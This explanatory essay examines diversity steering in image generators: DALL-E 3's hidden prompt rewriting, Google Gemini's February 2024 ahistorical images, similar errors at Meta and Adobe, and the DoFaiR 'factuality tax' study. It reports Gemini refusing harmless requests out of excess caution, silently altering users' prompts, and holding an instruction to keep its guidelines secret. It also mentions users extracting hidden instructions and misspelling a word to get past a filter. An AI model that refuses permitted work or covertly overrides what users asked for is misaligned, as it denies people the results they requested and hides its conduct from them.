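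Jahani and colleagues nevertheless describe the API's rewriting as silent and invisible to users. Both accounts can be true, because the field containing the revised prompt goes to the programmer's software, and app users see it only if the programmer displays it. The participants in their experiment used a custom website and didn't know that anything might change their prompts.

The evidence for ChatGPT comes mainly from its users. Newton noticed ChatGPT adding gender and racial diversity to prompts when DALL-E 3 came out, and Baum and Villasenor quoted DALL-E 3's full rewritten prompts in spring 2024. The instructions that The Decoder published required ChatGPT to summarize its prompts in plain text after making the pictures. An attentive user could therefore often see that ChatGPT had added a gender or race to "a veterinarian", although a summary might omit those details.

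Seeing the rewritten prompt didn't fully explain why it had changed. OpenAI's documentation for programmers, as users quoted it in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, gave two reasons for rewriting, safety and added detail. The quoted passage left out another reason, which was to diversify the people shown. Microsoft did list "more diverse" images among the goals of rewriting. Salvaggio (2023), in *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”*, argued that even the system card left too much hidden, including who decided on the changes and which groups they protected. Salvaggio also warned that such edits prevent users from discovering the model's real biases.

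The visible prompts gave researchers a new way to study steering. They could send "a doctor" a thousand times and count how often the rewritten text mentioned a woman or a Black person, without guessing anyone's sex or race from a picture. With DALL-E 2, they had to request pictures of people holding signs to try to reveal the hidden words. However, the count would miss any trait that the rewritten text left to the image model, as happened with Baum and Villasenor's prompt "a successful person".

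Programmers found it harder to reverse the edits than to find them. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?* said that they couldn't turn rewriting off but could include instructions in the prompt. On the forum, an OpenAI employee suggested a wording that began "I NEED to test how the tool works with extremely simple prompts". It worked for some programmers but not others. When it worked, it removed the added detail as well as the added diversity, which could make the pictures worse. Microsoft told its customers that they couldn't disable or customize the rewriting.

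DALL-E 3 users could ask for a white male doctor, but they had no reliable way to get a detailed picture of the doctor the model would have drawn without OpenAI's diversity instructions.

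## Google's Gemini in February 2024: what it drew and why

In February 2024, some users of Google's chatbot Gemini couldn't get a picture of a white person even when they asked for one. Google had added image generation on February 1, when the chatbot was still called Bard. Its announcement, *Bard’s latest updates*, promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals" and listed filters against violent, offensive and sexual pictures and against pictures of named people. It didn't mention steering what kinds of people would otherwise appear. A second Google post that day, *New and better ways to create images with Imagen 2*, introduced the image model behind the feature and reported "extensive adversarial testing and red teaming", meaning that testers had tried to provoke harmful pictures.

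### The pictures and the pause

Complaints about Gemini's images spread on X from about February 20. The Washington Post (2024) described a viral post in which the prompt "a portrait of a Founding Father of America" produced a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial clothes. In the same post, "an image of a pope" produced an Indian woman and a Black man, and "an image of a Viking" produced a non-white man and a Black woman. Another user asked for "a 1943 German Solidier" and got what looked like Black, Asian and Indigenous people in Nazi uniforms. Engadget reported in *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity* that the user misspelled the word deliberately because Gemini's filters would otherwise have blocked the request.

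Most of this evidence consists of screenshots, and AP could not verify which prompts had produced them. In the best check, Robertson tried several of the prompts for The Verge on February 21 and reported the results in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. A colleague got the German soldiers, with the same faults. "A US senator from the 1800s" returned what appeared to be three women of color and an Asian American man, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. But "the Founding Fathers" returned groups of almost entirely white men. Google had just promised to fix its historical pictures "immediately", so Robertson may have seen an early repair, or Gemini may have treated the founders as a group differently from a single unnamed founder.

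The broader claim that Gemini never drew white people was false. A Washington Post reporter got pictures of white people when asking for an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple, among others. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates ‘inaccuracies’ in race* described a failed attempt to replicate the complaints about non-historical pictures and said users' experiences varied widely.

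Gemini also refused some requests. One user asked for a glamour shot of a couple several times, changing only the ethnicity. Engadget reported that Gemini drew the couple when the prompt specified "Chinese", "Jewish" or "South African", but refused when it specified "white", citing the risk of "perpetuating harmful stereotypes". Some journalists said that Gemini had refused requests for images of Black people and of white people. After the pause, AP found that it also declined to illustrate the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests and Tiananmen Square.

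On February 21, Google said that drawing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" for a product with users around the world, but that Gemini was "missing the mark". Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google designed its image generation "to reflect our global user base" and would keep doing so for open-ended prompts, like a person walking a dog, but would adjust it for historical ones. OpenAI had given a similar explanation for DALL-E 2, but had named the world's population as its target. Google's users are a different group, and Google gave no figures for their race or sex.

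The next morning, Google paused all pictures of people and promised an improved version "soon", in a notice that Morris (2024) reproduced in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*. By then Elon Musk, who owned X and a rival AI company, had called Gemini racist, and the New York Post had put one of the pictures on its front page. More than a year later, a presidential order on government purchases of AI cited the pictures.

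### The two faults Google named

Google explained the errors on Friday, February 23, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless prompts that it wrongly treated as sensitive.

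The first fault explains Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers, and the second explains its refusal to draw a white couple. Users could easily mistake the two faults for a single policy, because someone who asked for a Swedish woman and got only women of color had much the same complaint as someone who asked for a white couple and was refused. But fixing one fault would not have fixed the other, since Gemini could have drawn the Founding Fathers accurately and still refused to draw a white couple.

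Raghavan also wrote that Google had wanted a request for football players to give a range of people, and a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" to give exactly that. If this account of Google's intentions is right, both the refusals and the altered history broke its own standard. Raghavan wrote that the caution had grown "over time", but the feature had been public for only three weeks, and the post didn't explain what had changed.

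Platformer attributed the refusals instead to the way Gemini rewrote prompts to add diversity. The added words could have made an innocent request look like one about race. The two faults may therefore have been less independent than Raghavan's account implies, though Google never described such a link.

### Why the rule has to recognize history first

A rule that assigned race at random, whatever the context, would rarely produce an all-white set of Founding Fathers. Suppose that a system makes four pictures for each request, each showing one person, and picks that person's race at random from five equally likely groups, one of which is white. These numbers are illustrative, not Google's settings. The chance that all four Founding Fathers are white is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 1 in 625.

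Changing the demographic target doesn't solve the problem:

| Chance that each person is white | Sets with four white people | Sets with no white people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (equal shares among five groups) | 0.16% | 41% |
| 56% (US population, counting white Hispanic people separately) | 9.8% | 3.7% |
| 72% (US population, counting them as white) | 27% | 0.6% |
| 98.7% | 95% | Almost none |

The rule would have to make 98.7% of people white to get the Founding Fathers right in 95% of sets. It would then also make nearly every doctor and dog walker white, the default that steering was supposed to correct. No single percentage works for both kinds of request, so the system has to decide whether a request is about the past before applying one.

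The table also shows that the viral screenshots reveal little about Gemini's settings. A set with no white people would be unremarkable at 20%, but even at 56% it would turn up about once in 27 tries, and people post the strangest pictures they get. A real system also might not pick each person independently. If it asked for four people of different races, a set of four white men would be impossible rather than rare.

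The check has to come before the image model receives the prompt. Once a rewriting step has changed "a Founding Father" to "an Asian Founding Father", the prompt contains no sign that the user didn't ask for that. Later safety checks wouldn't catch the change, because a picture of an Asian Founding Father breaks no safety rule. Morris quoted a user who found that adding "historically accurate" to a prompt made pictures of the Founding Fathers even less accurate, as one would expect if the system added diversity regardless of those words.

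Axios' *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* compared "show me a judge" with "show me a judge from the 18th century" and argued that AI tools of the time weren't smart enough to treat them differently. That seems too pessimistic about the easy cases. A language model in early 2024 could certainly have identified the signers of the Declaration of Independence as white men, so Google could have used one to check each prompt for a historical setting. Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) similarly suggested instructing the system not to insert diversity when the prompt involved a historical subject.

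Other cases are harder because historical groups were not always racially uniform. Two Black men sat in the US Senate in the 1870s, so an image of a Black senator from the 1800s is not wrong, though such senators were rare. The Washington Post pointed out that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and that several cardinals then considered possible successors to Pope Francis were Black men from African countries. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but a prompt for "a pope" gives no date, and a Black man is a reasonable answer if the user is imagining a future pope. A rule that turned diversity off for historical prompts would avoid the worst errors but leave these cases to the model's default.

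### What outsiders pieced together

Google confirmed that week that it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but did not say how. Most outsiders concluded that Gemini was adding words to users' prompts, as OpenAI had done. Ars Technica gave "South Asian" and "non-binary" as examples of the added words. Its article relied partly on an X user who said they had persuaded Gemini to describe its instructions. This is weak evidence by itself, since chatbots sometimes invent such descriptions.

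Gemini's replies also hinted that a hidden step may have been adding terms to users' requests. In an exchange that Know Your Meme reproduced, Gemini declined to draw a group of people and offered a text description with "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned", although the user had apparently mentioned none. If a hidden step had added those terms, Gemini could easily have treated them as the user's own words.

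Stronger evidence came from ImageFX, another Google tool that used the same Imagen 2 model. According to Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager*, ImageFX drew historical scenes correctly. This suggests that the fault lay in something Google had put between the user and the image model rather than in the model itself, though it doesn't show what that layer did.

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to prompts, perhaps at random, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or it might have been generating more pictures than it needed, say ten, and showing the four with the darkest skin. The first explanation fits the pictures of German soldiers better, because ranking can only select from pictures the model has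 already generated, and a model trained mostly on real photographs would rarely generate an Asian woman in a Nazi uniform unless the prompt asked for one.

*Google's Culture of Fear*, by Solana in the newsletter Pirate Wires, gives the most detailed account, based on anonymous employees. According to the article, Gemini sent each image request to a smaller language model that existed only to rewrite prompts for diversity. Google had trained that model on examples written by a third language model, which followed a "preamble" on diversity several pages long. A request for an auto mechanic became several requests, including ones for an Asian mechanic in overalls, a Black woman holding a wrench and a Native American man in a hard hat. The image model then checked the prompts against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked those too.

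The outline is believable because it resembles what OpenAI had documented for DALL-E 3, and because a list of different people would explain why Gemini's sets of images looked so deliberately varied. The details come from unnamed sources, and the article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programs. Its claim that the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity is one person's estimate.

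### Who decided, and who tested it

Google's leaders described the failure as a mistake in carrying out a reasonable aim. On February 26, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, called the feature "well-intended" but said Google had applied it "too bluntly" to historical figures, Mobile World Live reported.

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was harsher in a memo to staff the next day. Albergotti (2024), in *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’*, published the full text, which Google confirmed. Pichai wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias" and promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, a better launch process and more thorough testing. He did not name any team or decision. The memo covered Gemini's text as well as its images, because users had also complained about answers such as one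 comparing Musk's influence with Hitler's.

Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, gave a more specific cause. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*, quoted him as saying that "we definitely messed up on the image generation", mostly because of "not thorough testing". By then the affair had set off a $90 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. Brin also said that Google didn't know why its model "leans left in many cases". The example that followed was about text, in which he said ChatGPT and Musk's Grok had the same tendency, though critics could take his remark as an admission about the pictures. The claim that Gemini was already "at least 80% better" covered only the cases Google had tested.

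Brin's explanation is hard to reconcile with the "extensive adversarial testing" that Google had reported at launch. Both could be true if the testers had concentrated on harmful content. Testers checking whether Gemini would draw violence or a celebrity might not have thought to ask for a Founding Father, and they would have seen a diverse set of doctors as a success.

Testers inside Google reportedly raised problems with pictures of people. Android Authority's *Here's the controversial origin story of Gemini, complete with lots of racism* (2025) summarized a Wired investigation in which a former employee said that testers of an uncensored version had found that the prompt "rapist" tended to produce dark-skinned people. They asked for more time and urged the product team to block all pictures of people. The testers were worried about stereotypes, the opposite of the fault that later embarrassed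 Google. Android Authority inferred that the company then overcorrected.

Solana reported a different warning, citing people close to the project who said the Gemini team knew about "overdiversification" before launch. The two accounts don't conflict, since the first could describe the model before Google added its diversity step and the second could describe it afterward. If both are accurate, Google received warnings about errors in both directions and released the feature anyway. But both accounts depend on anonymous sources, and neither shows how far up the company the warnings went.

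No one has established who chose the policy. Solana's sources said that Google's Responsible AI team had championed the diversity step, but none could name a person responsible for the failure. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable with a lot of work. He guessed, from outside Google, that the people doing that work there "probably weren't given resources to do correctly in the time available".

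Google had been more cautious in 2022, when the researchers who built the first Imagen model decided not to release a public demo, partly because of concerns about bias and social exclusion, as AP noted. ChatGPT came out later that year, and Google began hurrying to catch up.

### The same errors at Meta and Adobe

Meta's image generator, Imagine, made similar pictures, which makes Google's internal politics a less obvious explanation for Gemini's. Axios' *Meta AI creates ahistorical images, like Google Gemini* (2024) reported on March 1 that Imagine drew Black popes and diverse groups of Founding Fathers. The prompt "A group of people in American colonial times" produced a group of Asian women, and "Professional American football players" produced only women in football uniforms. The similarity of the people within each of these groups suggests that Meta's system applied one added description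 to everyone in the picture, since choosing each person separately would usually give a mixture.

PetaPixel's *Meta's AI Image Generator Accused of Making 'Woke' Pictures Like Google* (2024) found that the same prompts were producing more accurate results by the following Monday. A change over a weekend points to an edited instruction or filter, because retraining an image model normally takes much longer. Ars Technica had noticed as early as December 2023 that Meta's tool seemed to be inserting diversity into its images.

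Adobe's Firefly is an even better comparison, because Adobe trained it on stock, openly licensed and public domain images instead of pictures gathered from the web. *Adobe Firefly repeats the same AI blunders as Google Gemini* (Albergotti, 2024) reports that it drew Black soldiers fighting for Nazi Germany, Black Vikings, and Black men and women at the constitutional convention of 1787. When Albergotti requested a comic book character who was an old white man, only one of the four pictures matched. The others showed a Black man, a Black woman and a white woman. Here Firefly overrode traits the user had stated, an error unrelated to recognizing history.

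An Adobe customer complained of almost the same problem in May 2023, nine months before the Gemini affair. The complaint attracted little attention, perhaps because Firefly was less well known and Adobe was less of a political target. Adobe told Albergotti that Firefly wasn't meant for photorealistic pictures of historical events, but conceded that these were "inadvertently off base" and said it could fix such problems by retraining the model or adjusting filters.

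Albergotti concluded that the problem was technical and not particular to Google. The evidence strongly supports the claim that it wasn't particular to Google. Three companies with different cultures, and at least two very different collections of training images among them, made the same kinds of mistake, so a shared method is the most likely cause. But a shared method doesn't rule out shared politics. All three companies had decided that varied pictures were better than the model's default, and anyone who objects to that decision can object to it at all three. The comparison mainly weakens the claim that something unusual about Google was needed to produce an image of a Black Nazi soldier.

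### How pictures of people returned

On February 26, Hassabis said that Google hoped to restore pictures of people within the "next couple of weeks", according to Bloomberg's *DeepMind Chief Says Google’s Bungled AI Faces Feature Is Returning Soon* (2024). Six months later, on August 28, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that paying subscribers would get early access to the feature, in English, with a new image model, Imagen 3. Engadget had described the original fault as overcorrection, but Google now said little about representation and emphasized that "you remain in control of the creative process". Users could ask Gemini to change a picture they disliked.

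The new version wouldn't support photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, any pictures of minors, or excessively gory, violent or sexual scenes, according to the statement in 9to5Google (2024). Google said that it had improved its test sets, done more red-teaming and adopted "clear product principles", and warned that some pictures would still be wrong. BGR's *Imagen 3 Image Generation Model Is Now Available All Gemini Users* reported that Google gave everyone Imagen 3 in October but let only subscribers generate pictures of people. Free users began to regain that ability in February 2025, about a year after the pause, according to 9to5Google.

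Google may also have changed how Gemini handles refusals. The Chinese site NetEase published what appear to be leaked instructions for the chatbot, which Google hasn't confirmed. Under them, the chatbot must pass every direct request for an image to the image model, even one that seems to touch on race, nationality or stereotypes, and let that model decide whether to refuse. If the text is genuine, Google addressed the second fault by barring the chatbot from refusing these requests itself.

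Google's current guidance mostly tells users to be specific. *Tips for getting the best image generation and editing* recommends describing details such as the action, location and style. Google's documentation for programmers distinguishes its current image models by speed, quality and ability to follow complex instructions. Advice to be specific helps users who already know what they want, but it doesn't settle who should appear when the prompt is only "a doctor". Raghavan's answer for such prompts in 2024 was a range of people.

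In a 2026 audit of requests like "a person", Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, one of Google's newer models, drew a white woman almost every time. Either Google no longer steers such requests toward racial diversity, or its steering has very little effect.

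## An experiment on diversity and historical accuracy

The screenshots of Google's Gemini showed that a diversity intervention can falsify history, but not how often it does. Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues measured the effect on two other generators, OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2, in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*. They requested pictures of people at real historical events, with and without an instruction to make them diverse, and compared the faces with the record of who took part. They call the loss of accuracy a "factuality tax".

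### How the benchmark works

The DoFaiR test set has 756 items, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each item names an event and a group of participants, and lists which races or sexes were in that group and which were dominant (most numerous).

The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to build most of the dataset. They asked it for famous events in each period from 1700 to 2024 and each of six regions, varying which race or sex was in the majority. They also asked it for three groups of participants in each event. They then sampled the results so that every region had 100 items about race and 26 about sex.

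The researchers used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to establish who had really taken part. GPT-4o wrote search queries, software retrieved matching Wikipedia passages, and GPT-4o answered from those passages and cited its evidence. The researchers discarded items for which GPT-4o found no evidence. Two student volunteers checked 130 items and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

These labels are coarse. They record whether a race was present but not its share, so leaving out a tiny minority lowers a picture's score as much as leaving out a third of the participants. The seven racial categories are White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. None of them fits Aboriginal Australians or Native Americans, although a third of the items come from Australia and North America.

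The researchers first used a basic prompt for the faces of representative people from the group. They then tried two diversity interventions. One, adapted from Bianchi and colleagues, added "from diverse racial groups". The other, from Bansal and colleagues, added that anyone could belong to the group "irrespective of their skin color or races". The researchers used similar wording for sex. A program called FairFace found the faces in each picture and assigned each face a race and a sex.

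### Scoring one picture

The paper's opening example is the Founding Fathers, who were all white. Suppose that DALL-E 3, told to draw them "from diverse racial groups", returns six faces, and FairFace labels three as White, two as Black and one as East Asian. These numbers are invented for illustration. The picture would get four scores:

| Measure | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant demographic accuracy (DDA) | (groups correctly dominant + groups correctly not dominant) ÷ all groups | (1 + 6) ÷ 7 = 100% |
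| Involved demographic accuracy (IDA) | (groups correctly present + groups correctly absent) ÷ all groups | (1 + 4) ÷ 7 = 71% |
| Involved demographic F1 (IDF) | 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + false + missing), worked out for present groups and for absent groups | 50% and 80%, average 65% |
| Factual diversity divergence (FDD) | (groups in the picture − groups in the record) ÷ all groups | (3 − 1) ÷ 7 = 29% |

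The printed formula for IDF adds its two parts, and the sum could exceed 100%, so the table averages them. For the other three measures, the benchmark score is the average over all pictures. An FDD of zero is best, since a positive score means too many groups and a negative one means too few.

The two accuracy measures are lenient because they give credit for absent groups. A picture showing all six Founding Fathers as Black would still score 71% on both, because it correctly leaves out five other races. The published counts imply that a generator drawing only white people at every event would get about 81% on DDA and 72% on IDA for race, higher than the 77% and 65% that DALL-E 3 got without an intervention. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing one generator with and without an instruction than for judging how accurate it is.

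### What the headline percentages mean

Wan and colleagues report that the interventions increased divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66% on average and reduced factual accuracy by 11.03%. Neither figure is a share of pictures. Both are changes relative to the score without an intervention, and the first comes from DALL-E 3 alone:

| DALL-E 3 | No intervention | "Diverse groups" wording | "Irrespective" wording |
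|---|---|---|---|
| FDD, race | 18.98 | 28.44 (up 50%) | 31.01 (up 63%) |
| FDD, sex | 5.22 | 21.33 (up 309%) | 21.13 (up 305%) |
| IDA, race | 64.90 | 56.63 (down 13%) | 56.39 (down 13%) |
| IDA, sex | 78.36 | 71.68 (down 9%) | 69.72 (down 11%) |

The four increases average 181.66%, which is high mostly because divergence by sex started from a very small number. The source of the 11.03% is less clear, because it matches the fall in accuracy for sex with the "irrespective" wording, but the four falls average 11.35%. Accuracy fell by about seven to nine percentage points.

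Without an intervention, DALL-E 3's pictures showed an average of 1.3 more races than the historical record supports. With an intervention, the average excess rose to 2.0 or 2.2.

The figures for sex, which account for most of the 181.66%, look unreliable. The paper counts women as present in 114 of the 156 items and men in 158, which is impossible. If those counts are roughly right, most groups included both sexes, and a generator that drew both in every picture would have an FDD of about 13%, well below the reported 21%. The paper also gives identical results for DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion on all four measures with the "diverse groups" wording, probably because of a copying error. The increase of 50% to 63% for race is a safer summary.

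FairFace also mislabels some faces. In *Fact-or-Fair*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) compared its labels with human ones on 100 generated pictures and found it wrong about sex 1.87% of the time and about race 19.63% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, FairFace would label everyone in an accurate picture of six white men as white only about 27% of the time. Some of the 1.3 surplus races therefore probably come from mislabelled faces. But FairFace labelled the pictures made with interventions and those made without, so its errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

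DALL-E 3 was also still rewriting prompts as usual, so the researchers measured the effect of adding an instruction to OpenAI's own. On Stable Diffusion, which had no such rewriting, IDA for race fell by only three to five points.

More diversity usually meant less accuracy, but not always. The number of races in the picture rose for 54.7% of the race items, and accuracy fell in 63.8% of those cases. In the rest, accuracy held steady or improved, presumably because some of these events involved people of several races whom DALL-E 3 had left out.

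### Fact-Augmented Intervention

Wan and colleagues' remedy, Fact-Augmented Intervention, adds historical information to the image model's prompt alongside the diversity instruction. In the simpler version, a language model generates a description of the make-up, by race or sex, of a group such as the Founding Fathers and turns it into an instruction for the image model. In the other version, the system first retrieves Wikipedia passages about the group, and the language model bases its instruction on them.

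The researchers also tried just telling a language model to "think step by step". This often failed because the model could recognize that only men had taken part and then plan how to change that, as the diversity instruction seemed to require.

The table gives DALL-E 3's results with the "diverse groups" wording, then with the "irrespective" wording:

| Added to the prompt | IDA, race | FDD, race | IDA, sex | FDD, sex |
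|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.9 | 19.0 | 78.4 | 5.2 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6, 56.4 | 28.4, 31.0 | 71.7, 69.7 | 21.3, 21.1 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8, 62.9 | 21.1, 23.5 | 70.0, 71.8 | 22.3, 22.6 |
| The same, with the language model's knowledge | 66.1, 60.9 | 22.0, 26.3 | 80.2, 78.1 | 3.9, 10.4 |
| The same, with Wikipedia | 68.6, 69.5 | 15.0, 14.4 | 77.5, 79.3 | 8.5, 0.9 |

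Wikipedia worked best for race, raising accuracy above the level with no intervention. Wan and colleagues describe the method as preserving diversity, but the pictures made with Wikipedia showed fewer races than those made with no diversity instruction. Less variety is a good result for pictures of the Founding Fathers, but the experiment doesn't show whether the system would still vary the people in pictures of "a doctor", because every DoFaiR item has a historical answer.

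The test also favored the Wikipedia version of the remedy, because it used the same kind of search that had produced the answer key. The experiment is good evidence that DALL-E 3 can follow historical instructions, but much weaker evidence that the instructions are right.

Looking up history makes each request slower and more expensive. It takes at least one extra call to a language model, and the Wikipedia version also needs a search and a lot of reading. OpenAI had already rejected a second rewriting step for DALL-E 3, partly because it would slow the product down. The image model must also be able to handle a long prompt. Stable Diffusion couldn't, and it produced faces so distorted that the researchers left it out of this test.

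The method is most likely to fail where historical records are thin or contested. Wan and colleagues removed items without evidence, so they did not test what happens when the answer isn't on Wikipedia. A language model might then guess, and the image model would receive the guess as a fact. Where historians disagree about who was present, the instruction must either follow one account or leave the choice to the image model.

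Historical records are often thin outside famous events. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 images of people doing ordinary things, such as cooking or listening to music, in different periods. They concluded that they couldn't establish reliable historical data for so many activities and places, so they used GPT-4o's estimates instead. The estimates were off by an average of 4.64 percentage points in education, agriculture and work, where they could be compared with statistics. The error may well be larger for other subjects, because these three have data going back to the 19th century.

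Their pictures also show that omitting a diversity instruction doesn't make a model accurate. They gave no such instruction to the three open models they used. By GPT-4o's estimates, FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking in every century. It also drew mostly women in scenes of education in the 17th and 18th centuries, when GPT-4o's estimates were mostly men.

### Methods that consider the context

The closest follow-up to DoFaiR tests for too little diversity as well as too much. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, used 20 open prompts such as "farmer" and 40 that imply a sex or race, such as "pope" and "samurai". They made 100 pictures per prompt with each of nine models and calculated two scores:

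precision = correct groups shown ÷ all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown ÷ all groups that should appear

Adding women to pictures of popes lowers precision, and drawing only male farmers lowers recall. Nearly all the models had high precision and poor recall, so their usual fault was too little diversity. The exception was Adobe's Firefly, which had the best recall but added inappropriate traits more often than the others. A year earlier, it had drawn Black soldiers in the German army.

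Friedrich and colleagues then tried to improve Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding "male" or "female" to prompts at random made the pictures more varied but also made some popes female. In a better method, a language model repeatedly completed a sentence about which sexes and races fit the prompt, and the system rewrote the prompt using the majority answers. This gave the highest precision and recall of the methods they compared. The test used only 60 prompts and relied on another model to label the faces, so the exact scores matter less than the fact that both measures improved together.

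Peinl (2025), in *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators*, got similar results with four ordinary language models. When the models rewrote the prompts, the share of non-white people in Stable Diffusion 3.5's pictures of jobs rose from 25% to between 48% and 57%. Peinl also tested five prompts from the viral Gemini posts and found historical errors possible but "not very likely". The language models seemed to adjust to context in other prompts too. Most wrote prompts with two women among four doctors but at most one among four soldiers.

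A system can also reduce such errors without looking anything up. *FairImagen* (2025) describes a method that edits the image model's numerical version of the prompt. Fixed diversity prompts added some women to pictures of "the Pope" and "the King of France", while this method kept the figures mostly male. It balanced the sexes less well in pictures of modern jobs, scoring 0.56 against 0.73 for the fixed prompts. The method probably leaves the Pope male because the model associates the word so strongly with men, and it could fail to correct a strong enough stereotype for the same reason.

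Retrieving information helps only if the system looks up relevant information. *KG-FairDiff* (2026) describes a system that consults about 1,200 stored facts before rewriting a prompt, but the facts concern stereotypes and cultures, and the system aims for equal shares of demographic groups. The paper tests it on occupations, not history, and reports that some results got worse on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The system in *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) instead has a language model find a demographic target for each prompt, with sources and a level of confidence. It records the target so that an auditor can compare it with the pictures.

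Other 2026 systems search the web before drawing. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) notes that Google's Nano Banana Pro can already search for text. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), a "gate" first checks whether a request needs outside facts, and the system then finds reference pictures, such as pictures of work clothes on a Chinese commune in the 1970s. These projects were built to get faces, objects and settings right, but the same check could trigger a search for who belonged to a historical group.

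### Whether the conflict persists

OpenAI tests its own generators for ahistorical pictures, but no outside group seems to have rerun DoFaiR on the image models of 2026. Indirect evidence suggests that blanket diversity instructions would still cause errors, and that a system that checks the context first could avoid most of the obvious ones. The more visible problem in current models is the opposite, the nearly all-white pictures reported in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*.

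One part of the conflict is mathematical and will remain however good the models become. Huang and colleagues proved that, for a question with k possible answers, a model that gives the right one a share *a* of the time can spread its answers only so evenly:

maximum evenness = −[*a* log *a* + (1 − *a*) log((1 − *a*) ÷ (k − 1))] ÷ log k

Evenness runs from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when all are equally common. With four racial groups, a model that is right 90% of the time can score at most 0.31, and one that is always right scores 0. This trade-off applies only when someone wants both accuracy and an even spread on the same question. Huang and colleagues want accurate answers to questions of fact, and varied answers where a statistic about a group shouldn't decide what an individual looks like.

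DoFaiR's two interventions added the same words whatever the event. The experiment therefore shows a conflict between historical accuracy and rules that ignore context, not a general conflict between accuracy and diversity. A generator can draw the signers of the Declaration of Independence as white men and still vary the people it draws as doctors. Requests like "a person cooking in the 17th century" are harder because they name a period but no place. The historical record doesn't determine who should appear, so the developer still has to choose a target.

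## What critics and defenders concluded from the Gemini failure

Almost everyone who wrote about Google's Gemini in early 2024 agreed that it shouldn't have drawn Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniforms. Critics thought Google was distorting history to suit its politics, while defenders thought the company had a reasonable aim but carried it out badly.

Critics accused Google of falsifying history, treating requests differently depending on the race they named, and imposing its politics on users. They often made these charges together, but the evidence for each is different, and so are the replies.

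### Falsified history

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, quoted the passage in George Orwell's *1984* in which the ruling party has repainted every picture and rewritten every book. He accused Google of "creating entirely new realities" and so sacrificing its mission to organize the world's information. He thought the most generous explanation was that Google feared criticism. Baker (2024), in *Google's Gemini Tells Us Exactly What's Wrong with Silicon Valley*, argued that the pictures were deliberate.

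In a post that Thompson reproduced, the forecaster Nate Silver wrote that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed" and that drawing groups such as Vikings or hockey players was "the base case, not an edge case". That seems right about the rule, which somebody wrote on purpose, but probably nobody at Google wanted the image of a Black German soldier. Brown (2024), in *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024*, noted that some people suspected Google of sneaking "progressive fan fiction" into the past. The images of Black and Asian Nazis seem to count against that suspicion, because a progressive retelling of history would be unlikely to include them.

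In Stratechery's *Aggregator’s AI Risk*, Thompson quoted a possible version of the rule, which an X user claimed to have extracted from Gemini. It told the model to specify different genders and ethnicities "if I forgot to do so", so that "all groups are represented equally", and to keep these guidelines secret. Thompson hadn't extracted the text independently, but it would explain much of Gemini's behavior. It contains no exception for history. Its "I" is supposed to be the user, which may be why Gemini once credited a user with diversity terms the user hadn't typed. Equal shares would also often leave no white people in a set of four pictures, even without a rule against showing them.

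The comparison with Orwell exaggerates the danger of these particular pictures. Orwell's Party destroys the originals, but anyone can still look up the Founding Fathers. A less absurd error would mislead more people. If Gemini had drawn an 18th-century scientific academy in which a third of the members were women, many users would have believed it and nobody would have posted a screenshot. In *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic*, Solana worried similarly about small, unannounced changes to albums, books and search results, and thought Gemini had at least made the problem obvious.

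### Unequal treatment by race

Critics complained of unequal treatment because Gemini refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races, and because it seemed to add diversity mainly to groups that were historically white. In *Why we should worry about progressive AI* (The Spectator Australia, 2024), Yascha Mounk reported that Gemini drew Black people for present-day Nigeria and Asian men for Chinese kings, but included a woman and a Black man among its top results for an English king.

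A correction that mostly affects white people can be fair if the model's default images mostly show white people. When nearly all the doctors a model generates are white, for example, making them more varied means replacing white doctors. But this doesn't justify refusing a request for "a white family", because the user has specified a race and there is no default to correct. It also doesn't explain Gemini's inaccurate images of English kings, since if Gemini could generate a Chinese king who looked Chinese, it could have done the same for an English king.

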